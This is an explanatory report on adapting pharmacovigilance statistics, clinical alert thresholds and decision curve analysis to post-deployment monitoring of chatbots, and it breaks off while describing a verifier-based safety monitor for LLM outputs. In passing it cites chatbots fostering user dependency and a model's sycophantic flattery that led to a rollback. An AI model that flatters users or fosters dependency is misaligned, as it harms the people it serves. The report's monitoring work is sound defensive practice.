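*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) set the best-known cut-offs: at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. The dependency complaints pass all three. In drug safety, a combination of product and harm that passes may become a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between the two and deserves investigation.

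Evans and colleagues applied these cut-offs to 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patient's underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. Complaints about chatbots can similarly reflect a condition the user already had. If lonely people prefer a particular model because it is warm, that model will attract more dependency complaints even if it makes nobody lonelier.

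### Why small counts need shrinkage

A ratio based on one or two reports can be enormous by luck, and a large database contains so many combinations of drugs and reactions that some are bound to be lucky. The information component (IC) deals with this by adding a half to both the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*:

$$\text{IC} = \log_2\frac{O + 0.5}{E + 0.5}$$

*E* is the number of reports expected if the product and the complaint were unrelated. With one complaint where the company expected 0.1, the raw ratio is 10 but the adjusted ratio is only 2.5. With 100 complaints where it expected 10, the raw ratio is still 10 but the adjusted ratio is 9.6, because adding a half to each number makes little difference when the numbers are large. Statisticians call this pull toward a ratio of 1 shrinkage.

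For the new model, *E* is 3,000 × 84 / 23,000, or about 11.0, and the IC is 1.10. Analysts usually flag a combination when the lower end of the 95% interval for the IC is above zero. Here the lower end is about 0.41, so the Bayesian measure flags the combination, as the simpler ones do.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) estimates the amount of shrinkage from the database itself. It treats *O* as a random count with mean *λE*, where *λ* is the true ratio, and fits a distribution of *λ* to all the combinations in the database. This distribution is the starting assumption for each combination, which its own reports then update:

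$$\text{EBGM} = \exp\left(\text{E}[\ln \lambda \mid O]\right)$$

If most combinations have ratios near 1, one surprising report moves the estimate very little. A common cut-off requires the fifth percentile of the updated distribution, called EB05, to be at least 2. Fitting the distribution takes many combinations, and a company with five models and 40 kinds of complaint has only 200. The IC seems more practical for such a company because it uses fixed halves instead of a fitted distribution.

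### How well the cut-offs perform

The choice of measure matters less than the choice of threshold. *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) compared versions of the PRR, ROR, IC and EB05 and found that the ROR, with suitable thresholds, could approximate all the others. It recommended choosing a measure mainly for ease of use and interpretation.

The European regulators flag a combination when the lower end of the 95% interval for the ROR exceeds 1 and there are enough reports. Candore tested two minimum counts against known reactions:

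| Minimum number of reports | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 35.6% | 15.3% |

Raising the minimum number of reports from 3 to 5 reduced the number of false flags per true one from about eight to between five and six, and lowered sensitivity by 5 percentage points. These false-flag figures may be somewhat too high, since a real reaction that nobody had yet recognized would count as a false flag. Raising the limit on the ratio worked less well, because it lost appreciable sensitivity and removed few false flags. The regulators chose a minimum of 3 reports for drugs under additional monitoring and 5 for the rest. A chatbot company could likewise use a lower minimum for a recently released model.

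A sensitivity of around 40% means reports alone are an inadequate safeguard. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested whether screening would have found reactions earlier than regulators did. It covered 405 important reactions that regulators added to drugs' official descriptions between 2003 and 2007. Screening with the PRR would have found 54% of them earlier, by an average of 2.45 years, and 20% later. It never flagged the remaining 27%. Regulators would have had to assess about seven flags for each reaction they caught early. The study recommended using the statistics in addition to established methods, which seems right for AI companies too.

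A lead of 2.45 years is longer than many chatbot versions stay in service, so a company would have to screen weekly or monthly, with fewer reports each time. With 10 models and 50 kinds of complaint, it would also test 500 combinations at each review, and by chance about 11 would have a high share of complaints and a chi-squared above 4. The other two criteria would remove some of these, but how many depends on the company's data. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises organizations to test a screening system on the database where they will use it.

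### From a flag to an action

Passing a cut-off only starts the regulators' review. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes the steps that follow, and a company could adapt them to the 24 complaints:

| Step | What regulators decide | What a chatbot company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a combination deserves a look | Notice that dependency complaints pass the cut-offs |
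| Validation | Whether the evidence justifies further analysis | Remove duplicates and read the complaints |
| Confirmation | Whether the EU's safety committee should discuss it | Have a named safety lead accept or reject the case |
| Prioritization | How urgent it is | Estimate how many people it affects and how badly |
| Assessment | Whether there is a new or changed risk | Examine sampled conversations, replays and rollout data |
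| Recommendation | What to do | Choose between monitoring, a mitigation and a rollback |

Duplicate reports found during validation can eliminate a signal. If 10 of the 24 dependency complaints turned out to be repeats, the PRR would fall to 1.56 and the chi-squared to 2.3, both below their cut-offs. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency assessed more than 200,000 pairs of possible duplicates. A chatbot company should also expect many duplicates, because one person may complain by email, in the app and on social media.

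Validators also look for evidence that the drug caused the reaction in individual cases. They check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped, and returned when the patient resumed. A company can ask similar questions about users who switch between models. If several people spent less time with friends after moving to the new model, recovered after going back to the old one, and relapsed after returning to the new one, their cases would be much stronger evidence than the same number of complaints without that history.

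Regulators have 30 days to confirm a validated signal, and confirmation does not mean that the drug caused the reaction. Few potential signals are confirmed. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 in 2025. It closed 894 (74%), continued to monitor 99, and was still reviewing 175 at the end of the year. The other 33, or 2.7%, went to the EU's safety committee.

The committee assessed 60 signals in 2025, including 27 from national regulators. For 26 of them it recommended a change to the product information, such as a new warning, and in one of those cases regulators also wrote to health professionals. Routine monitoring was enough for 12, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine. The outcomes listed at the end of the year included no withdrawals.

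These steps would be too slow for some harms, so the 2017 guideline includes a faster route. A manufacturer must notify regulators within three working days of recognizing a safety problem that needs urgent attention, and regulators can act before they finish the formal assessment. Under the guideline, manufacturers should keep less urgent matters out of this route to avoid overwhelming it. This supports a similar route for severe harms at a chatbot company, alongside the ordinary review and with a strict definition of which cases qualify.

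### When the company knows how many people were exposed

Disproportionality is a substitute for a rate, and AI companies can often calculate the rate itself because their logs record how many people used each model and for how long. A disproportionality ratio also depends on how many other complaints each model draws. Suppose two models have 10 million users each and draw 30 dependency complaints each. The older model draws 10,000 complaints in total, while the newer one, which has fewer bugs, draws 5,000. Dependency complaints are equally common on both, but the newer model has a PRR of 2.0 and a chi-squared of 7.5, enough to pass the cut-offs of Evans and colleagues.

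Drug regulators have also built systems that count exposure. In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, insurers and health systems keep their own records of prescriptions and diagnoses and run the agency's queries on them. Sentinel's pilot program repeatedly compared heart attacks among new users of the diabetes drug saxagliptin with those among users of other diabetes drugs. It found no higher risk in the drug's first five years on the market.

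For repeated checks of this kind, the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at a chosen level. At time *t*, with *c* complaints so far and *μ* expected from the baseline rate, it computes

$$\text{LLR}_t = c_t \ln\frac{c_t}{\mu_t} - (c_t - \mu_t)$$

whenever *c* is greater than *μ*, and zero otherwise. An alarm occurs when this log-likelihood ratio passes a limit that depends on the false-alarm rate and on how long the monitoring will last.

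Suppose older models draw 3 dependency complaints per million user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using the product for one week. The company plans to watch the new model for about 6.7 million user-weeks, long enough to expect 20 complaints at the older models' rate. For a 5% false-alarm rate over the whole period, the limit on the test statistic is about 3.63. After 2 million user-weeks, the expected count is 6. Thirteen complaints by then would give a statistic of 3.05, which is below the limit, and a fourteenth would raise it to 3.86 and trigger an alarm.

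The betting method described earlier requires the company to choose in advance what size of increase to look for. MaxSPRT uses whatever increase best fits the data so far, which helps when nobody knows how large the harm might be, but the company has to fix the length of monitoring in advance. MaxSPRT also needs an accurate baseline. If the true rate on older models were 4 per million instead of 3, the expected count would be 8, and fourteen complaints would give a statistic of only 1.8.

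### What distorts user reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists three things that raw incident counts combine: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much people use the systems, and how readily people notice and report the harm. Exposure logs correct only for the amount of use. The table shows how several other changes would affect the worked example without changing how harmful the new model is.

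| What changes | PRR | Dependency complaints per user of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.67 | Baseline |
| An outage adds 3,000 login complaints about the new model | 1.33 | Unchanged |
| A news story triples dependency complaints about every model | 2.64 | Tripled |
| A news story triples them for the new model only | 7.87 | Tripled |
| The other models drew 160 dependency complaints instead of 60 | 1.00 | Unchanged |

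The outage is an example of masking, in which one very common complaint hides another. Drug regulators had this problem on a large scale during the pandemic, and in 2025 a European working group finished assessing how COVID-19 reports had masked others. A company can guard against masking by removing complaints about outages and billing before it calculates the ratio. Masking does not affect the rate per user, which is another reason to use that rate when exposure data are available.

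If a news story makes people more likely to report dependency on any chatbot, the ratio barely moves, but a maxSPRT comparison with last year's rate would probably raise an alarm. A company therefore benefits from tracking both the ratio and the rate. If the story is about one model, both will rise, and the company then needs evidence that doesn't depend on who chooses to complain, such as the share of sampled users who show signs of attachment. It can also check whether the complaints describe problems that began before the story appeared.

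Lawsuits can have the same effect as press coverage. Candore recommended excluding litigation reports from the ROR calculation but still reading them when evaluating a signal. That seems a sensible rule for chatbot companies too, since a wave of similar legal complaints is weak evidence of how often a harm occurs but may contain unusually detailed accounts of it.

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. The European Medicines Agency notes that disproportionality assumes a diverse set of comparison products, most of which do not cause the event. A drug database contains thousands of substances, but an AI company may have only a few models, all trained in similar ways. If they all foster dependency, the ratio will be close to 1. A rate per user would not help if the company compared it only with the rate for its own earlier models.

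A database shared between companies would provide a more varied comparison, but a European pilot suggests that companies might not search it very productively. From 2018 to 2025, drug manufacturers monitored EudraVigilance for selected substances. They sent regulators 61 standalone signal notifications, of which 13 were valid and one became a confirmed signal. A regulator or an independent body would probably have to do much of the searching.

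Dependency can be hard to detect from user reports because people who rely heavily on a chatbot may be happy with it. Some may complain only when the company changes or removes the model they are attached to. A complaint about the new model could then be evidence of dependency on the old one, so staff should record which model the person was using when the problem began.

Despite these weaknesses, reports can reveal problems that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also point out that established high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them.

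### Proposals to adapt pharmacovigilance to AI

In 2021 Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare, as *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* recounts. More recent proposals apply the idea to AI in general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls an adverse event reporting system "a critical first step" toward using data to assess the benefits and costs of regulation. It also advises weighing the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them.

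*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* proposes standardized adverse-event reporting for health chatbots, but says the methods need adapting to products that change continuously and whose behavior depends on the dialogue. Each complaint record therefore needs the exact model version, system prompt and date, or the company will combine complaints about different products in the same row of the table.

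No proposal yet includes a tested cut-off. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports no agreement on how to analyze AI incident data or compare it over time, and no validated method for monitoring AI after deployment.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) contains the most specific proposal for escalation. It calls for an independent body to monitor deployed AI with a separate baseline for each age group, because an overall baseline can hide what is happening in one group. For example, longer sessions might indicate healthy engagement in adults but dependency in adolescents.

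The dependency complaints show why age matters. In both scenarios below, they make up 24 of the new model's 3,000 complaints and 60 of the other models' 20,000, as before, so the overall ratio is still 2.67.

| Scenario | Age group | New model | Other models | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | Teenagers | 22 of 1,100 | 42 of 2,100 | 1.0 |
| | Adults | 2 of 1,900 | 18 of 17,900 | 1.0 |
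| Harm to teenagers | Teenagers | 12 of 300 | 10 of 1,000 | 4.0 |
| | Adults | 12 of 2,700 | 50 of 19,000 | 1.7 |

In the scenario with younger users, dependency complaints make up the same share of each model's complaints within each age group. The overall ratio is high only because more of the new model's complaints come from teenagers. In the other scenario, teenagers have a ratio of 4.0 and a chi-squared of 12.5, while adults do not meet the cut-offs. An overall ratio of 2.67 would understate the problem for teenagers, and a mitigation for all users might be unnecessary.

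Evidence from drug safety supports analyzing age groups separately, within limits. The European Medicines Agency reports that subgroup analysis improved sensitivity and precision in large international databases. It lists age and region among the most promising ways to divide the reports. Small databases may not benefit, and Candore found smaller gains when he required at least five reports. A chatbot company would also have to estimate many users' ages, and its errors would put some users in the wrong group.

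Williams and Scurrell also propose escalating by severity instead of by the number of incidents. A single severe incident involving a vulnerable person would trigger escalation, while a large number of mild ones might not. They give no numerical thresholds and acknowledge that the characteristics they use to judge vulnerability still need testing.

European drug regulators similarly keep a list of serious events that medicines are known to cause, and review reports of them even when the statistics show nothing unusual. In Candore's evaluation, about 14% of the drug-event combinations that this list added beyond the statistical flags were real reactions, compared with 11% for the ROR with a minimum of three reports. Reviewing every important fatal event added combinations of which only about 2% were real. A company could reasonably have someone read every report of a suicide or of a user who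 stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice, starting with the first one. Because these yields are low, the report alone would justify an urgent investigation and help for the people involved, but not an automatic rollback.

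## Clinical alert design: setting the threshold by what acting on it costs

A drug regulator can take 30 days to decide whether a signal deserves further work, but a nurse has to leave another patient to answer an alert. Hospitals therefore judge an alert by the work and harm it causes as well as by its accuracy. An alert that is right one time in ten may be well worth having if the response is to check the patient's record, but it could do more harm than good if the response is a risky treatment.

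### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then tested the model on patients Epic had not used to develop it (an external validation). They studied 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 and counted a patient as flagged if the score reached 6. That threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

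| Group | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had sepsis | 2,552 | 7% of hospitalizations |
| Flagged by the model | 6,971 | 18% of hospitalizations |
| Flagged and had sepsis | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases, 12% of flags |
| Flagged, had sepsis and did not get timely antibiotics | 183 | 7% of sepsis cases, 2.6% of flags |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. These figures overstate its usefulness, because most of the 843 patients it correctly flagged received timely antibiotics. The alert could have sped up treatment for at most 183 people, or one in 38 flagged patients. An AI company should likewise count how many of its alarms revealed problems staff did not already know about. For example, an alarm about flattery is of little use if it comes a week after users have posted many examples on social media.

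Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the lower one. Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who responds, since a team with no other duties can check more patients than a nurse on a busy ward.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A threshold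 copied from another company, or from the same company's product in another country, could therefore perform very differently.

The measured burden of false alerts also depends on whether one counts patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version, without local adjustment, in 31,951 hospitalizations. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they counted each prediction, which is closer to what clinicians experience. A company that checks a metric every hour should report both how many alarms its staff received and how many incidents those alarms concerned.

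Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though it can't make them more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours made a model worse at separating patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who would not. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A company that mutes a repeated alarm should let it sound again if the metric gets clearly worse.

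Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the second version on 198,494 visits before deciding whether to use it. At a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, its positive predictive value was 11.4% under one definition of sepsis and 6.8% under another. The model ran silently, so clinicians never saw its predictions. A company can test a new threshold the same way, by counting the alarms it would have raised over several weeks before anyone has to answer them.

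### Matching the response to the score

English hospitals use an early-warning score with several thresholds. The National Early Warning Score 2, or NEWS2, adds up points for six vital signs and other measurements, such as pulse and temperature. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) gives the response to each score:

| Score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
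|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine care |
| 1–4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 on any one measurement | Hourly | The medical team reviews the patient |
| 5 or 6 | Hourly | Urgent assessment by clinicians skilled in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a critical-care team |

A moderately high score leads to closer observation and a response that takes fairly few resources, and only a very high score brings in the most specialized staff. Single measurements have their own rule because a total can hide one extreme value. A company that combines many metrics into one safety score would need a similar rule.

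Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, calculated what these responses would require at a large Birmingham hospital. They used data from 100,362 admissions and counted deaths and transfers to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. The table gives sensitivity and evaluations for the first score of each day. The staffing figures cover every score, at one hour per response.

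| Threshold | Sensitivity | Evaluations per event | Full-time clinicians per 100 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 66% | 141 | 24.4 |
| 5 or more | 46% | 52 | 7.8 |
| 7 or more | 26% | 25 | 2.7 |

Around the usual thresholds, raising sensitivity by 10 percentage points doubled the number of alerts. Hospitals would have to pull nearly eight extra clinicians per 100 beds from other work. Pankhurst and colleagues concluded that the recommended responses needed re-evaluation.

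Averages can hide how few extra events a looser rule catches. Flagging patients with a 3 on any one measurement, as well as those with a total of 5 or more, raised the number of evaluations per event from 52 to 76. But the addition flagged 8,040 more scores and caught only 20 more events, or about 400 evaluations per extra event. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, which counted a wider range of clinical events, reported only about 14 alarms per extra event from a similar addition to a score for frail older patients. Before loosening a threshold, a company should work out how many extra alarms it will get for each extra harmful change it catches.

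Some hospitals keep the number of alerts manageable by letting senior ward nurses stand down an alert, for instance when the patient already has a treatment plan. Nurses can also escalate a worrying case with a score below 5, as *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* explains. Similar discretion would be useful at an AI company if staff record each use and the reason.

*Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that NEWS predicts deterioration, but that reviews and randomized trials have not found a clear clinical benefit from it or similar scores. Similarly, a company's accurate alarm could prevent no harm if staff already knew about the problem or had no effective response.

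### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts as they receive more of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts in systems that check their orders. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two large academic medical centers rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Clinicians often have good reason to reject an alert, so an override isn't always a sign of fatigue.

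Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about matters such as vaccines and screening tests, and accepted 19% of them. They also received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

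The study found no sign that clinicians grew tired of new reminders over time, though it could test only six reminders. Other research has found such fatigue. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for removing repeated and uninformative alerts seems stronger than for changing how alerts look.

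Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive threshold catch fewer problems. Suppose one threshold detects 80% of harmful changes and produces 10 alarms a week, and staff properly investigate 90% of them. A looser threshold detects 90% but produces 40 alarms a week, and staff have time to investigate only half. If they can't tell in advance which alarms are real, they will find 72% of harmful changes with the stricter threshold and 45% with the looser one.

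Hospitals also distinguish interruptive alerts from passive ones. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of recommending a heart-failure drug: an alert that interrupted doctors as they entered an order, and an entry in the sidebar of the patient's record. A company's equivalents are a message that wakes the person on call and a dashboard entry that somebody reads each morning. An interruption makes sense only if waiting until morning would cause appreciable harm.

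Doctors interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted fewer, less disruptive alerts that they could customize. The study recommends devoting more resources to maintaining and retiring alerts, and involving the people who receive them in that work. A company could review each threshold every six months and remove any that has produced only false alarms, unless it guards against something rare and severe.

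### When an alarm justifies a rollback

Medical statisticians have a simple formula for how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. It applies equally well to a rollback. Let *p* be the probability that a release is harmful, given the alarm. Let *C* be the cost of rolling back a harmless release, and *B* the net benefit of rolling back a harmful one, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of the rollback. Rolling back is better than leaving the release in place if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

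$$pB > (1-p)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

*Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the same derivation for a medical treatment. The fraction on the right is called the threshold probability. If failing to roll back a harmful release is nine times as bad as rolling back a harmless one, the threshold probability is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%.

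Suppose 5% of a company's releases are harmful, and its alarm detects 80% of those but also goes off for 10% of harmless releases. In 1,000 releases, the alarm goes off for 40 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so its positive predictive value is 40/135, or about 30%. That is enough to justify a rollback if a missed harm is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false rollback. A company that considers a missed harm nine times as bad would therefore roll back, while one that considers the two equally bad would only investigate.

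These comparisons leave out the option of investigating first and rolling back only if the harm is real. Suppose the harm would continue for 20 days without a rollback, and an investigation always finds the right answer and costs 5% as much as a false rollback. A one-day investigation then loses 5% of the benefit of a correct rollback, and a seven-day one loses 35%. The table gives the expected value of each option after an alarm, in units of the cost of a false rollback.

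| Option | Missed harm nine times as costly | Equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the release in place | 0 | 0 |
| Roll back at once | 1.96 | −0.41 |
| Investigate for one day first | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Investigate for seven days first | 1.68 | 0.14 |

Even when a missed harm is nine times as bad, a quick investigation is better than an immediate rollback. If the investigation would take a week, the company should roll back first and investigate afterwards. Rolling back first becomes the better choice when investigating would lose about a quarter of the benefit, so a company that can diagnose problems quickly will need fewer precautionary rollbacks.

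The least certain number in this calculation is likely to be the share of releases that are harmful. If a company has made 20 releases and one was harmful, its best estimate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Across that range, the positive predictive value of the same alarm goes from 1% to 73%. The company can write down a plausible range for the share, check whether it would make the same decision throughout, and investigate before acting if it wouldn't.

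### What a false rollback costs

A rollback removes every improvement in the release along with the suspected fault. If the release fixed a security hole or reduced some other harmful behavior, the old problem comes back. Businesses that have adapted their products to the new model have to adapt them again. Engineers have to manage the rollback safely, which took OpenAI about 24 hours for GPT-4o, and meanwhile they can't work on other alarms.

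Some users also become attached to a model's personality. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that active users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, describes a study that De Freitas and other researchers published in 2026 about two updates that each changed a chatbot's personality. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update.

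| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else." The posts on mental health included words such as "depressed" and "suicide," but the researchers did not assess anyone clinically. People who post on Reddit are probably more devoted to these products than the average user, so the percentages can't be applied to all users. Neither update was a rollback, but the study is good evidence that withdrawing a personality distresses some people.

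Distress is a cost of a correct rollback as well as a false one. If a rollback costs *K* in either case and prevents harm *H* when the alarm is right, then *C* = *K* and *B* = *H* − *K*, so the threshold probability is simply

$$p_t = \frac{K}{H}$$

In the example with a 10% threshold, the harm is ten times as bad as a rollback. If distress made a rollback twice as bad, the threshold would rise to 20%, and an alarm with a 30% positive predictive value would still justify a rollback. If distress made it four times as bad, the threshold would be 40% and the alarm would no longer justify one.

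How much a rollback distresses users probably depends heavily on timing. In the first few days of a release, it returns them to a personality they already know, but after a year it takes away one they may rely on. This gives a company another reason to detect problems early, besides limiting the harm itself, and a reason to give users notice before withdrawing an old model when there is no emergency.

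### Net benefit and decision curves

The threshold probability can also help a company choose between alarms. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for this in 2006, called decision curve analysis. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the net benefit of a test as

$$\text{NB} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi - (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\pi) \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

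Here *π* is the share of cases that are harmful and *p*ₜ is the threshold probability. The formula subtracts false positives from true positives after converting them to the same unit. At a threshold of 10%, nine false rollbacks cancel out one correct rollback. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares the test with always acting and never acting.

The next table compares the alarm from the rollback example with a stricter one, which detects 60% of harmful releases and goes off for 2% of harmless ones. The figures are net benefits per 1,000 releases. Never rolling back has a net benefit of zero.

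| Cost of a missed harm relative to a false rollback | Threshold probability | Original alarm | Stricter alarm | Roll back every release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | 39.0 | 29.8 | 40.4 |
| 9 times | 10% | 29.4 | 27.9 | −55.6 |
| 4 times | 20% | 16.3 | 25.3 | −187.5 |
| Equal | 50% | −55.0 | 11.0 | −900.0 |

When a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false rollback, the original alarm is slightly better. Its net benefit of 29.4 is equivalent to catching about 29 harmful releases with no false rollbacks. The stricter alarm is better when a missed harm is less than about 7.6 times as bad as a false rollback. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad, rolling back every release has the highest net benefit. The company should therefore not release models with a 5% chance of such severe harm until it has better tests.

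Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the threshold probability. The company should first set a reasonable range for how many false rollbacks are worth one prevented harm, and then see which alarm does best across that range. Otherwise, people who prefer a particular alarm can look for a ratio that favors it. People will disagree about the ratio, but a regulator can examine a stated ratio much more easily than a threshold with no stated reason.

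Decision curves also require care with scores that look like probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the sepsis model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. An LLM judge's harm score of 0.6 may be no better calibrated. Before comparing such a score with a threshold probability, a company has to check how often conversations with that score are harmful.

### Too many charts

A company that tracks 40 metrics in 10 groups of users has 400 charts. If each chart has an average run length of 370 days when nothing has changed, the company will get an average of 400/370, or about 1.1, false alarms a day. If a harmful change occurs once a month and always raises one alarm, only about 3% of alarms will be real. A holiday or an outage can affect many charts together, which doesn't change the average number of false alarms but makes them arrive in clusters. Staff can investigate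 each cluster as one incident.

One remedy is to use fewer charts. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) suggest that hospitals monitor a language model's general capabilities instead of each task separately. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model for three kinds of summary. Each kind has only a few reports of missing information, and the pattern is clear only when the hospital pools them. If three independent charts of equal size are each 1.8 standard deviations above the baseline, none raises an alarm, but the pooled chart is 3.1 standard deviations above it and does. A company should still keep separate charts for teenagers and any other group in which harm would be especially serious.

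False-discovery control adjusts the threshold to the number of charts that have moved. The standard procedure, from the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, uses p-values. A chart's p-value is the probability of a movement at least as large as the observed one if nothing has really changed. The company sorts its *m* p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a target *q*, and finds the largest *k* for which

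$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then raises alarms on the *k* charts with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share *q* of a day's alarms will be false, counting days without alarms as zero. This holds if the charts are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation.

With 400 charts and a target of 10%, a chart raises an alarm alone only if its p-value is at most 0.00025. A chart with a p-value of 0.001 is outside three-sigma limits but raises no alarm if no other chart has moved. At least one of 400 unchanged charts will have a p-value that small on about one day in three. If the six smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.0009, 0.0011 and 0.0014, all six charts raise an alarm, because the sixth is below its limit of 0.0015.

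Under the 10% target, a day when nothing has changed has up to a 10% chance of a false alarm, which adds up to about three days with false alarms a month. If harmful changes occur less often than that, the alarm will be false on most days that have one. The target therefore doesn't guarantee that 90% of a month's alarms are real, and the company still has to calculate the positive predictive value over a longer period.

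A persistence rule requires a change to last or recur before anyone acts. The table compares several rules for 400 independent charts and gives the average time each rule takes to detect a two-sigma rise on one chart.

| Rule | False alarms across all charts | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Outside three sigma once | About one a day | 6.3 days |
| Outside 4.5 sigma once | About one a year | 161 days |
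| Outside three sigma on two successive days | About one a year | 46 days |
| Outside three sigma, then confirmed the same day in a new sample four times as large | About one a year | 7.5 days |

Confirming an alert with a larger sample removes nearly all false alarms and adds only about a day to the average delay. It works this well only if random sampling causes most of the variation. If an exam season has made users more anxious, a second sample from the same day will show the same rise. Waiting for another day's data has a similar weakness, because behavioral metrics are often autocorrelated. Neither rule should delay the response to a very large jump or to a report of severe harm.

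### Alerts on single responses

Alerts on individual conversations have the same problem on a larger scale. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple way to limit their false alarms. As a model writes, a second model called a verifier repeatedly scores how safe the output is so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold *λ*. To choose *λ*, the company runs the monitor on *n* conversations that people have labeled safe and counts the number *k* that raise an alarm. It then takes the highest threshold for which

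$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \leq \epsilon$$

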